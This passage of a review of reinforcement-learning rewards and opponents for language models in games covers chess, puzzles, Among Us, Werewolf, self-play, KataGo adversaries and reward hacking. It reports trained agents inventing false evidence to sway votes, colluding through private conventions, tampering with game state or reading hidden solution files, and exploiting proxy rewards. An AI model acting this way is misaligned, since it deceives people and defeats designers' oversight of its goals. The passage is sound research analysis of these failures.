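A small example shows the difference between the two kinds of reward. A boat at point A can go to point B, and from B it can go either to the finish or back to A. Finishing pays 10, and γ is 0.9. One designer adds a bonus of 3 for each arrival at B. Another sets the potential to 2 at A, 5 at B and 0 at the finish. With these potentials, going from A to B earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, going back to A costs 3.2, and finishing earns 5 instead of 10. The discounted totals are:

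| Plan | Reward for finishing only | With the bonus at B | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Circle once, then finish | 7.29 | 12.72 | 5.29 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 15.79 | −2 |

With the bonus, circling forever is the best plan. The potential lowers every plan's total reward by exactly 2 compared with no extra reward, so going straight to the finish remains best. The boat still gets an immediate reward for going from A to B, which is what shaping should provide.

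The theorem does not guarantee fast learning. Q-learning is a method that stores an estimate of future reward for every action in every state. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect in Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, and a poor guess can slow learning.

Language models trained with REINFORCE or GRPO do not store such estimates, but the potential can still act as a baseline for them. With γ = 1, the extra rewards from turn t to the end of the game add up to −Φ(s_t). If each turn gets credit for the rewards from that turn on, its total is R − Φ(s_t), the game's result minus an estimate for that position. If every turn instead gets the total for the whole game, the extra rewards subtract the same Φ(s_0) from all of them and do not help separate good moves from bad ones.

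### Grading chess moves

Chess is a natural place to try intermediate rewards because chess engines can estimate how good a position is. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. Each model saw a position and its legal moves, reasoned in writing and chose one move, which ended the episode.

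One study compared two rewards for training a model on chess puzzles. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else. The dense reward scored each move by the probability of winning after it, as estimated by a separate network trained on 15 billion examples labelled by the chess engine Stockfish. With the sparse reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all miss the solution, because they all score 0. The dense reward still separates a reasonable move from a blunder.

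The dense reward usually worked better, and the sparse reward failed completely on two of the three models. But every model levelled off at solving around 25% to 30% of the puzzles, while a chess model rated 1800 Elo solves 66.5%.

The reward is unlikely to explain this ceiling. A model cannot collect extra points by going in circles when each episode is a single move. GRPO also subtracts the average score of the attempts at each position, so rewarding the probability of winning after a move has the same effect as rewarding the change in that probability. A model could learn to copy the network's mistakes, but the network solves 95.4% of the puzzles.

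Hwang and colleagues tested whether the models lacked examples of good reasoning. They fine-tuned two of them on 1,000 explanations of chess moves by o3, a stronger OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. The models then wrote more thorough reasoning but stopped improving at a similar level, and one did worse than before.

They concluded that the models knew too little about chess from pretraining. Every model scored 0% when asked to write down the position that would result from a given position and up to five moves. The versions tuned to follow instructions picked the better of two moves 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. On this view, reinforcement learning can strengthen knowledge a model already has but cannot easily supply what is missing. The evidence fits, although the position test required an exact answer in chess notation and may understate what the models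 knew.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, offer some support for this explanation. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on discussions of chess rules and tactics, then on recorded games, and finally trained it using GRPO with rewards from Stockfish. Training moved the model from near the bottom of their leaderboard to the strongest of the models that do not reason at length before answering. But knowing the rules is not enough to play well. The best reasoning models they tested could identify pieces and list legal moves almost perfectly, yet none beat an engine that plays at the level of an average amateur.

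### How well language models play chess now

The ceiling that Hwang and colleagues found applies to small models from 2024 and their particular training, and general models have since improved. Chessdom reported that in August 2025, o3 led a chess ranking based on games without tools, with an estimated human rating of 1686. By April 2026, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro led a different chess ranking with a rating of 1869, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The two scales may not match, so the difference between these ratings does not measure progress. Stronger general models have appeared since April.

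A language model can play chess far better with part of a chess engine inside it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a model with 4 billion parameters that Princeton researchers released in October 2026. A network from the engine Leela Chess Zero reads the board, and a small language model turns its output into a move and an explanation. Queen is rated 2697, while the engine's network alone is rated 2987. Without that network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. This shows that Queen's strength depends on specialised chess knowledge, but not how well the language model could have learned to play alone, because its training had taught it to rely on the network.

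### When one part of the reward is easier

Designers often add several intermediate rewards together, and a model may then improve only on the easiest one. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) first trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a reward that summed points for legal moves and points for good moves. The model learned to earn the points for legality, but its moves became worse than they had been before reinforcement learning.

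Kshirsagar then rewarded only legal moves. An illegal move or a false claim of checkmate scored −1. Other legal moves scored exp(−c/120), where c is how much worse the move was than Stockfish's best, in hundredths of a pawn. The best move scored 1, and a move one pawn worse scored 0.43. With this reward, the share of legal moves rose from 38% to 52%, and false claims of checkmate fell from 28 in 100 positions to none.

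The model still found Stockfish's top move only 10% of the time, about as often as a player choosing legal moves at random. The new reward may have favoured legality too much. Replacing an illegal move with a terrible legal one raises the reward by about one point, as much as replacing that terrible move with the best one. Move quality alone determines how the attempts in a group compare only when all of them are legal, and nearly half the model's moves were still illegal at the end of training.

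### Using a solver to score every turn

Some puzzles have solvers, programs that can find the shortest solution from any position. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used solvers to score each turn of a language model's play in three single-player games: Minesweeper; Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets; and Rush Hour, where the player slides cars to clear an exit.

The solver calculates N(s), the smallest number of moves needed to win from position s. A turn that leads from s to s′ scores N(s) − N(s′). A move along a shortest solution scores +1, a wasted move scores 0, and a setback scores less than 0. A move that makes the puzzle unsolvable, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner it can't leave, scores −N(s). CAST rescales these scores, multiplies them by 0.1 and adds them to the usual advantage from the final result.

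Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that initially solved an average of 16.6% of puzzles at the difficulty levels used for training. Reinforcement learning on results alone raised this to 44.7%, and the same method with CAST's scores raised it to 62.1%. On harder levels, the scores raised the success rate from 18.7% to 28.4%. With the scores, training matched the best performance of the results-only method in 50% to 60% as many steps. The solvers added almost nothing to the training time, nearly all of which went on generating text and updating the model.

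CAST's raw score is a difference in potential, with −N(s) as the potential and no discount, apart from the special rule for unsolvable positions. But Wang and colleagues compress each score x to asinh(x), which hardly changes small numbers but shrinks large ones, to stop a few very large penalties from dominating training. The theorem does not cover these compressed scores. Suppose a careless push makes the solution five moves longer, and five good moves then make up for it. The raw scores add up to zero. After compression, the push scores −2.31 and the good moves score 0.88 each, for a net gain of 2.09.

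This gain probably does little harm, because CAST gives each turn only its own score. The careless push still gets a penalty, and the good moves that follow do not make it more attractive. Compression also helped in practice, since the model learned more slowly and finished lower without it.

With too much weight on the solver, performance in Sokoban rose quickly, peaked early and then fell. Following a perfect solver would win every solvable puzzle, so the failure did not come from a conflict between the solver and the goal. A model that is far from perfect may learn badly from a poor mixture of an intermediate reward and the final reward, even when both favour the same perfect play.

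Wang and colleagues also replaced the exact solver for Rush Hour with a network trained to estimate how good a position was. The model did nearly as well, which suggests that the method could work in games without an exact solver, as long as the estimates are accurate.

### Whether to spread credit or locate it

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coverage, Not Targeting* that when individual turns are scored, giving some credit to every necessary turn is more important in some tasks than locating the moves that mattered. They studied customer-service agents that use software tools, not game players. To exchange a customer's order, for example, an agent must look up the customer, the order and the replacement product before changing the database.

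For each of five runs, they collected one batch of attempts and trained several copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on it for a single update. The copies therefore learned from identical attempts and differed only in their rewards. The researchers then scored how much of the required result each copy achieved on new tasks:

| Reward | Turns that received credit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | None | 0.522 |
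| Success or failure | All | 0.484 |
| Progress by the end | All | 0.563 |
| Progress by the end | Turns with visible progress | 0.510 |
| Progress by the end | Random turns (four runs) | 0.513 |

Giving a reward at the end for partial progress worked better than rewarding only complete success. A version with just three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept almost all of the benefit. But concentrating the credit on turns with visible progress removed the gain, and concentrating it on random turns did no worse.

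Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the checking program, which detected only changes to the database. In 98% of attempts, all the detected progress therefore fell on one turn, the final change. Success needed a chain of five to eight steps, but the look-ups before the final change received no credit. In a simplified simulation, concentrating credit worked better than spreading it only when the checker could confirm about 80% or more of the necessary steps.

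A longer comparison, with a different model and benchmark, supports the explanation. It kept the total credit fixed and varied how many turns shared it. Over 20 runs, the success rate was 4.8 percentage points lower when one turn received all the credit than when every turn shared it. The gap disappeared when the credit was spread over every use of a tool.

CAST avoids this problem because its solver can score every turn, including moves that only prepare for later ones, and because every turn also keeps its share of credit for the result. A reward for captures in chess would probably have the same weakness as the database checker, since it would not reward the quiet moves that make a capture possible. Zhou and colleagues isolate the effect only in comparisons that cover a single update, so their results don't show how the differences would develop over a full training run.

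### Rewards for listening and speaking

No solver can score a sentence in a game of conversation, but the game program stores every player's hidden role. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses these roles to reward the crew in a version of the hidden-role game Among Us. Four crewmates and one impostor move around a small grid of rooms. The crew wins by completing tasks or voting out the impostor, who tries to kill crewmates without attracting suspicion. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss it and vote.

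Before the discussion and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom they would vote for. The model answers with a probability for each player, which allows two kinds of additional training:

- For listening, the model adjusts its parameters to reduce −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the real impostor. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the hidden role as the correct answer.
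- For speaking, a crewmate earns the change in the living crewmates' combined probability for the real impostor. If three crewmates go from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 after a message, the speaker earns 0.4.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model won less than 20% of games before training. With both additions, it won twice as often as it did with plain reinforcement learning, which rewarded only winning and completing tasks. Most of the improvement came from listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. When Sarkar and colleagues applied plain reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned to identify impostors, the model soon went back to voting at random.

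The crew could also beat stronger opponents. Sarkar and colleagues repeatedly trained new impostors to beat the crew and new crews to beat those impostors. The crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

The speaking reward resembles a difference in potential, because it measures a change in the crew's beliefs. But each speaker is rewarded only for the changes their own messages cause, so the rewards need not cancel for any one player. If the impostor misleads the crew and a crewmate then restores the crew's earlier beliefs, the crewmate earns a reward even though the crew is no closer to the truth than before the impostor spoke.

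The reward also doesn't depend on how a speaker persuades the others. The trained crewmates often accused the real impostor, but they sometimes invented evidence to get enough votes. A false report that convinces the crew of the right answer gets the same reward as a true one. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and call for future work on truthfulness.

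Training all the crewmates together caused another failure. Sometimes they learned to say nothing, so only the impostor spoke and everyone voted against the speaker. They also learned to wait in the first room and vote out anyone who left. These tricks won almost every game against the first impostors, but they would fail if the impostor knew about them or if one of the crewmates had not learned them. The researchers prevented them by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others could not rely on every crewmate following the same trick.

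### Keeping the win rate as a check

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, compared rewards for winning with rewards for particular social skills. They first trained one player in six games on results alone, while the other players' models stayed fixed. In Werewolf, the average reward, which here equals the share of games won, peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Secret Hitler, which has formal elections and votes on policies, it ended at about 0.63. In Avalon, where players vote on teams for missions, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39.

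The opponents did not change, so they cannot explain the instability. The trained player's role varied from game to game, which may have contributed, and a single peak in a noisy curve may be partly due to luck. Rewards for winning can also work in these games, since they improved the model that He and colleagues trained.

Zhang and colleagues then trained separate skills, including working out hidden roles from a record of the game. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on this task rose from 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. It improved most on later days of the game, when there was more evidence, which suggests that it had learned more than the format of the answer.

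Another task was to influence a vote on an Avalon team. The other players voted once without seeing the model's message and again after reading it, so the researchers could measure the message's effect. After training, the vote matched the model's goal 11 to 21 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

Influence helps only if the player knows whom to accuse. In a test without training, Zhang and colleagues told models on the villagers' side in Werewolf to plan how to influence others, to track hidden roles, or both. One model won 21% of games with neither instruction, 12% with only the instruction about influence, and 34% with both. A reward for influence alone could likewise make a mistaken player more persuasive.

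For full games, Zhang and colleagues combined rewards for identifying roles, coordinating votes and moving the group's decisions in a useful direction. They trained all the players on one side together and left winning out of the main reward, using the win rate only to check progress. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf and from 10% to about 95% in the nine-player version. People also rated the trained models as more strategic, persuasive and socially useful.

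These results are much better than those from training on wins, but the training setup changed along with the reward. The earlier experiments trained one player alongside fixed teammates, while these trained a whole side together, and that side controlled more of the votes. The silent crewmates in Among Us show that a team trained together can reach an almost perfect win rate through a private convention. Games with unfamiliar teammates and adaptive opponents would better test whether the players had learned general social skills.

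Each of these intermediate rewards is a new proxy that training can exploit. In early Avalon runs, one shaped reward for role identification made the model better at detecting evil players but less accurate about good ones. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a reward for plain accuracy. Potential-based shaping is an exception in theory because it cannot change the best policy. But it requires a fixed potential that depends only on the state, and a crew's beliefs don't meet that requirement because they change as the crewmates learn and depend on what the players say.

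Designers can notice some of these failures if they keep the win rate out of the reward. If a model's influence score rises while its win rate stays flat, the score has stopped measuring something useful for winning. But designers can't use the win rate to detect a harmful habit that helps the model win. For example, when a crewmate invents evidence against the real impostor, the speaking reward and the win rate can both rise.

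## Whom should the model play against?

A model's win rate depends on its opponents. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) gives an example from a 50-round game of hide-and-seek. As the seeker, one trained language model averaged 26.9 points against a program that repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss. The same model lost 1.5 points to a program that models its opponent, and 11.9 points to GPT-5.4. Its results as the hider were similar.

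The opponent matters even more during training because it affects which positions come up and which moves win. Designers can use a fixed opponent, a copy of the model, or a population of past or different models.

### Opponents that are too weak or too strong

A fixed opponent is the simplest choice. Its policy never changes, so the game becomes an ordinary single-player task, as *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) points out. How much the model learns depends partly on the opponent's strength.

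In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), Zhang, Rong and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2-7B, a small language model, on six games including Connect Four and Liar's Dice. Each copy learned from games against a different opponent: a player that moved at random, the model itself, or one of six search programs of increasing strength. They calculated how often each move in each position led to a win. Training then favoured moves that won more than half the time and discouraged the rest.

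Before training, the model won 57% of its games against the random player, about 50% against itself, and between 5% and 35% against the search programs. All the trained copies faced the same four test opponents, including GPT-4, and the one trained by self-play improved most. In uneven games, the stronger side kept winning in the same few ways, so the model saw less variety. Games against strong programs also gave it few winning moves to learn from. Duplicating examples from these games to match the amount of self-play data made the results worse.

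The 50% cutoff probably exaggerates the problem with strong opponents. If the model wins only 5% of its games, even its best moves will usually fall below the cutoff, and training will discourage them. A baseline such as RAE, which compares each result with the expected one, would give those moves credit. Strong fixed opponents can also work if the model already wins sometimes, as Gemma did in He and colleagues' experiments.

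### Why a flat 50% says little

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a random player and two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. The models trained against Mistral and Gemini improved on reasoning tests at first and then levelled off, while self-play led to larger gains. The win rates followed a very different pattern:

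| Training step | Gemini-trained model against Gemini | Self-play model against its version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

A self-play win rate near 50% is compatible with fast progress, no progress or decline. Any model wins half its games against an identical copy, counting draws as half a win and averaging over both roles, and that rate stays the same if both sides improve equally. So although only the Gemini-trained model's win rate rose, the self-play model may have improved too.

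Playing an earlier version is slightly more informative, but the win rate stays close to 50%. If a model won 51.7% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier throughout training, and these gains added up as the Elo formula assumes, it would win about 84% of games against the untrained model after 384 steps. But distinguishing 51.7% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 3,500 games.

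Progress in self-play therefore has to be measured externally, for example in games against opponents the model did not train with. Liu and colleagues tested their self-play model against Gemini-2.0-Flash on the three training games and three new ones. Its average win rate was 59.5%, compared with 18.7% for the untrained model. Some of this improvement may come from learning to follow the rules. The untrained model did worse than a random player at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker, and an instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% without any self-play.

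Liu and colleagues interpret the rise from 0% to 62.5% as exploitation: the model found weaknesses in Gemini's play instead of continuing to learn. The rise alone isn't enough evidence for this, because a model that was getting better at the games would also beat Gemini more often. The stronger evidence is that reasoning scores levelled off, but this could have other causes. At step 16 the model was losing every game, which left it almost nothing to learn from. It may also have improved at the games in ways that don't help with reasoning tests. Testing the Gemini-trained model against unfamiliar opponents of similar strength would separate these explanations, since a large drop in its win rate would point to exploitation.

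### Exploitability and cycles

A policy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent scores against it, on average, than that opponent would score if both sides played perfectly. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best opponent always chooses paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, averaging +0.25 per round. Perfect play by both sides averages 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

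The same player averages 0 against itself and gains 0.25 per round against an opponent that always chooses scissors. Neither result reveals the weakness. Finding it requires searching for an opponent that exploits it, and in a large game even a thorough search may miss the best one.

Self-play can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that plays too much rock learns to play more paper when trained against a copy of itself, then more scissors, then more rock again. Each version can beat the previous one without the model getting any better, so small, steady wins against recent versions do not prove lasting progress.

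### Training against past versions

One remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the mixture of everything its opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent's earlier rocks still count when a player chooses its next move. Each player's newest choice keeps changing, but the mixture of all its past choices approaches one third of each, which no opponent can exploit.

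Practical versions save copies of the model during training and draw opponents from them. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* uses the latest copy with a fixed probability and otherwise picks an older one at random. Raising this probability makes the opponents stronger but less varied. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model playing random past versions wastes time on opponents that are far too weak or too strong. Prioritised fictitious self-play reduces this waste by choosing difficult opponents more often.

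Training against a pool of past versions does not always produce a stronger player. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained small programs, not language models, to play a card game. With PPO, programs that played their current copies scored 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% on three tests, while those that played past versions scored 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6%. With a second learning method, training against current copies also worked better than training against past versions or one fixed rule-based opponent. The paper's explanation is that a current copy gets harder to beat as the program improves, while a pool provides more variety but less pressure.

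These tests measure average strength, so they can miss the main intended benefit of a pool, which is to remove weaknesses that a determined opponent could find.

### A poker player with no choices

*A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the opponent. The learners were small programs that store values in tables or simple neural networks, not language models. Most experiments used Kuhn Poker, in which two players each put one chip in the pot, receive one of three cards and choose whether to bet.

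Halfway through training, Kujur removed the first player's ability to bet or to call a bet. That player could only check, then fold if the opponent bet. Its average result per hand depended on the opponent:

| Opponent of the restricted player | Average chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Learner that keeps adapting in self-play | −0.93 |
| Learner trained with a population of five policies | −0.42 |
| Fixed equilibrium player | −0.23 |

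The adaptive opponent learned to bet on every hand and take the pot. The restricted player would have lost one chip per hand, but the opponent still made 15% of its decisions at random to explore. Half of those random choices were checks, which lead to a showdown that breaks even on average, so the expected loss is 0.925 chips per hand, almost exactly what Kujur measured. The equilibrium player's strategy assumes that its opponent can call, so it bets on only four hands in nine after a check and misses most of the available profit.

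The restricted player follows the same forced policy in all three cases, and a perfect opponent would always win one chip per hand from it. Its losses differ because some opponents exploit this weakness more fully than others. Kujur describes the large loss as a collapse driven by the opponent's adaptation, but the player was equally exploitable in all three cases. Someone who tested it only against the fixed opponent would greatly underestimate how exploitable it is.

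The collapse also depends on an extreme restriction. When Kujur removed only the opening bet, so that the player could still call or fold later, the average loss in self-play was 0.065 chips. The evidence on populations is less clear. Kujur writes that larger populations reduce the damage, but the reported loss rose from 0.275 chips with three policies to 0.598 with fifteen. The result for five policies comes from only three runs.

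### Hidden weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Go is a more realistic test because its best programs learned through self-play to beat every human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It started against earlier, weaker versions and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

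The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game early, while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked this strategy and trained again, the new adversary let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not defend in time. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

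The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. This is a rock-paper-scissors cycle at a level of skill where some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare. Self-play had made KataGo extremely strong against sensible opponents but left a serious weakness that they seldom expose.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

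- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The original adversary then never won, but further training raised its win rate to 92%.
- The researchers alternately trained KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the earlier adversaries, but two newly trained ones won 90% and 81% of their games. The second used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program.
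- They built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that one too.

The defences did make attacks harder. Against KataGo's May 2024 network with a very large amount of search, the best adversary won 56% of games. But most successful attacks were still variations on the ring, which a beginner can learn to defend against after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues ruled out one type of network as the cause and suspect self-play, since an opponent with the same strength and habits may never expose certain mistakes. The nine-round defence shows that adding one adversary at a time does not add enough variety to fix this.

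KataGo is still very strong against ordinary play. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A month later, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported former champion Ke Jie's claim that people can beat top programs without a head start by deliberately playing foolishly. He said this in a livestream, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier experiments.

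### Why the guarantee does not cover cooperation

In theory, self-play can produce an unexploitable policy in a two-player zero-sum game. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent that departs from equilibrium cannot reduce the model's expected result, whoever that opponent is. KataGo's weakness is consistent with this theory. The theory describes an idealised process that finds the best replies, but real training explores only a tiny part of Go.

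Cooperation lacks this protection because a partner who chooses differently can hurt both sides. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and must both keep left or both keep right. A model playing with a copy of itself can avoid every crash under either convention, so self-play can't teach it which one people use. If it learns to keep left, it will crash into people who keep right. The silent crewmates in Among Us relied on a shared convention of this kind.

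### Bargaining with itself and with people

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested how serious this problem is for a language model using Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game that other researchers had used to train negotiation bots in 2017. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows what the items are worth to them, but not what they are worth to the other player. After discussing a deal, each privately writes down what they will take. If the two lists add up to exactly the available items, each player scores the value of the items they take. Otherwise, both get zero.

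Liao and colleagues changed the objective with one number, λ. If a player's own items are worth X and the other player's items are worth Y to that player, the reward is

R = X + λY

With λ = 0, players care only about their own points, but they still need a deal. With λ = 1 they share a common goal, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum. For each objective, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself per round. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also had people play 1,175 games with models trained for the first two objectives. The average scores were:

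| Objective | Self-play, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Joint points (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

Scores rose 14-fold and 17-fold in self-play, and 6-fold and 2.5-fold with people. The increase with people was smaller in cooperative games, partly because people had helped the untrained model reach deals, which raised its starting score. The model had clearly learned something that also worked with people. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for it to develop habits that work only with its own copies, and that pretraining on many people's writing may have an effect similar to playing with varied partners. But cooperative scores with people began to fall before the tenth round.

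Most of the improvement came from reaching deals more often. When the model played for its own points against itself, the share of games with a deal rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. Dividing the average scores by these shares gives about 6 points per deal both before and after training. In games with people, scores did not rise with training when the researchers excluded games without a deal. The model had learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but it showed little sign of having learned to bargain better.

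Cooperative self-play improved the deals, but less so in games with people. After training, 90% of self-play games ended in a deal that could not be improved for one player without hurting the other, compared with only 38% of games with people.

In the zero-sum version, the model reached more deals with itself but did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests about 95% of its games with people ended without a deal. It had learned to write down the other player's share instead of its own. If two copies agree to split three books two and one, and each writes the other's share, their lists still add up to three. But if a person plays the model and writes their own share, both lists show the person's share, so they add up to two or four and the deal fails.

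Self-play failed in the one version that its guarantee covers, but perfect play in that version need not involve a deal. A player who claims every item can never score below zero, because either the lists do not match or the other player has claimed nothing. Both players can therefore secure zero, and neither can count on more. The training method also rewarded deals that earned no positive score. Few games had positive scores, so Liao and colleagues kept zero-scoring games that ended in a deal as training examples, and two copies of the model could produce such deals with a private convention.

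## Why can a model win more and still miss the goal?

Designers usually reward wins because they expect winning to go along with something else, such as sound reasoning or honest persuasion. The win rate is then a proxy for that quality, and training can raise the win rate while the quality stays the same or gets worse. Using better opponents makes the game harder to win but cannot make winning the right target.

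### How a proxy stops working

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Most people now quote a later wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and a true reward that expresses what the designers want. Another reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

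One example is a simulated road network with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner. But training on average speed taught the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true score, which penalises commuting time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

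Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a stricter test, calling two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If a model may choose its actions at random, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which at least one reward is constant.

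Mixtures of policies show why the exceptions are so few. Suppose three ways of playing are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the designers and earn 0, 1 and 1.1 in training. Both rewards rank them in the same order, but they disagree about a model that chooses the worst and the best with equal probability. That model is worth 1.5 to the designers, more than the middle option, but earns 0.55 in training, less than the middle option. This test shows only that optimising a proxy could do harm, so Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more useful for judging a particular training run.

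### Where the gap comes from

A reward can part from the designers' goal in three different ways, and each needs a different repair.

A learned reward model can give high scores to bad play. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* describes agents trained from scratch on reward models that the researchers had frozen after successful runs. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the real game score fell sharply. When people kept labelling new clips during training, they could mark such behaviour as bad, and the researchers saw no lasting reward hacking.

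The game's code can also differ from the rules its designers intended. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests models in environments with deliberately planted ways to cheat, including bugs in the game logic. Some bugs clearly raised the models' win rates, but others were hard to turn into wins. Reading a hidden file that contained the solution helped more reliably. Models that win at chess by tampering with the stored position also exploit a difference between the code and the intended rules.

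Finally, a game's code can be correct while the designers care about something other than winning. The crewmates in Among Us who invented evidence against the real impostor won under the intended rules, and the boat in CoastRunners collected points exactly as the game awarded them. In a milder case, the people who compared clips of Montezuma's Revenge marked an agent down for dying. The game's score has no penalty for death, so an agent that maximises the score has no reason to avoid a death that doesn't lower it.

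### Pushing a reward model too far

Much of the early measurement of this problem in language models concerned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a designer can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. They needed too many measurements to afford human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's scores for the policies' outputs.

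They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times further out. The smaller model's score keeps rising throughout, so a designer who watched only that score would see no sign of trouble. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

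The true score rises more slowly than the smaller model's score and eventually falls, for two reasons. First, selecting high scores partly selects errors that happen to raise the score. If the smaller model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, only half of any increase would be real. Such noise slows progress but cannot reverse it. Second, training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, which Gao and colleagues consider the main cause of the decline. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

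Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. Leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits policies trained directly on comparisons. It measures quality by preference win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge.

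More recent work shows how much data such optimisation needs. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

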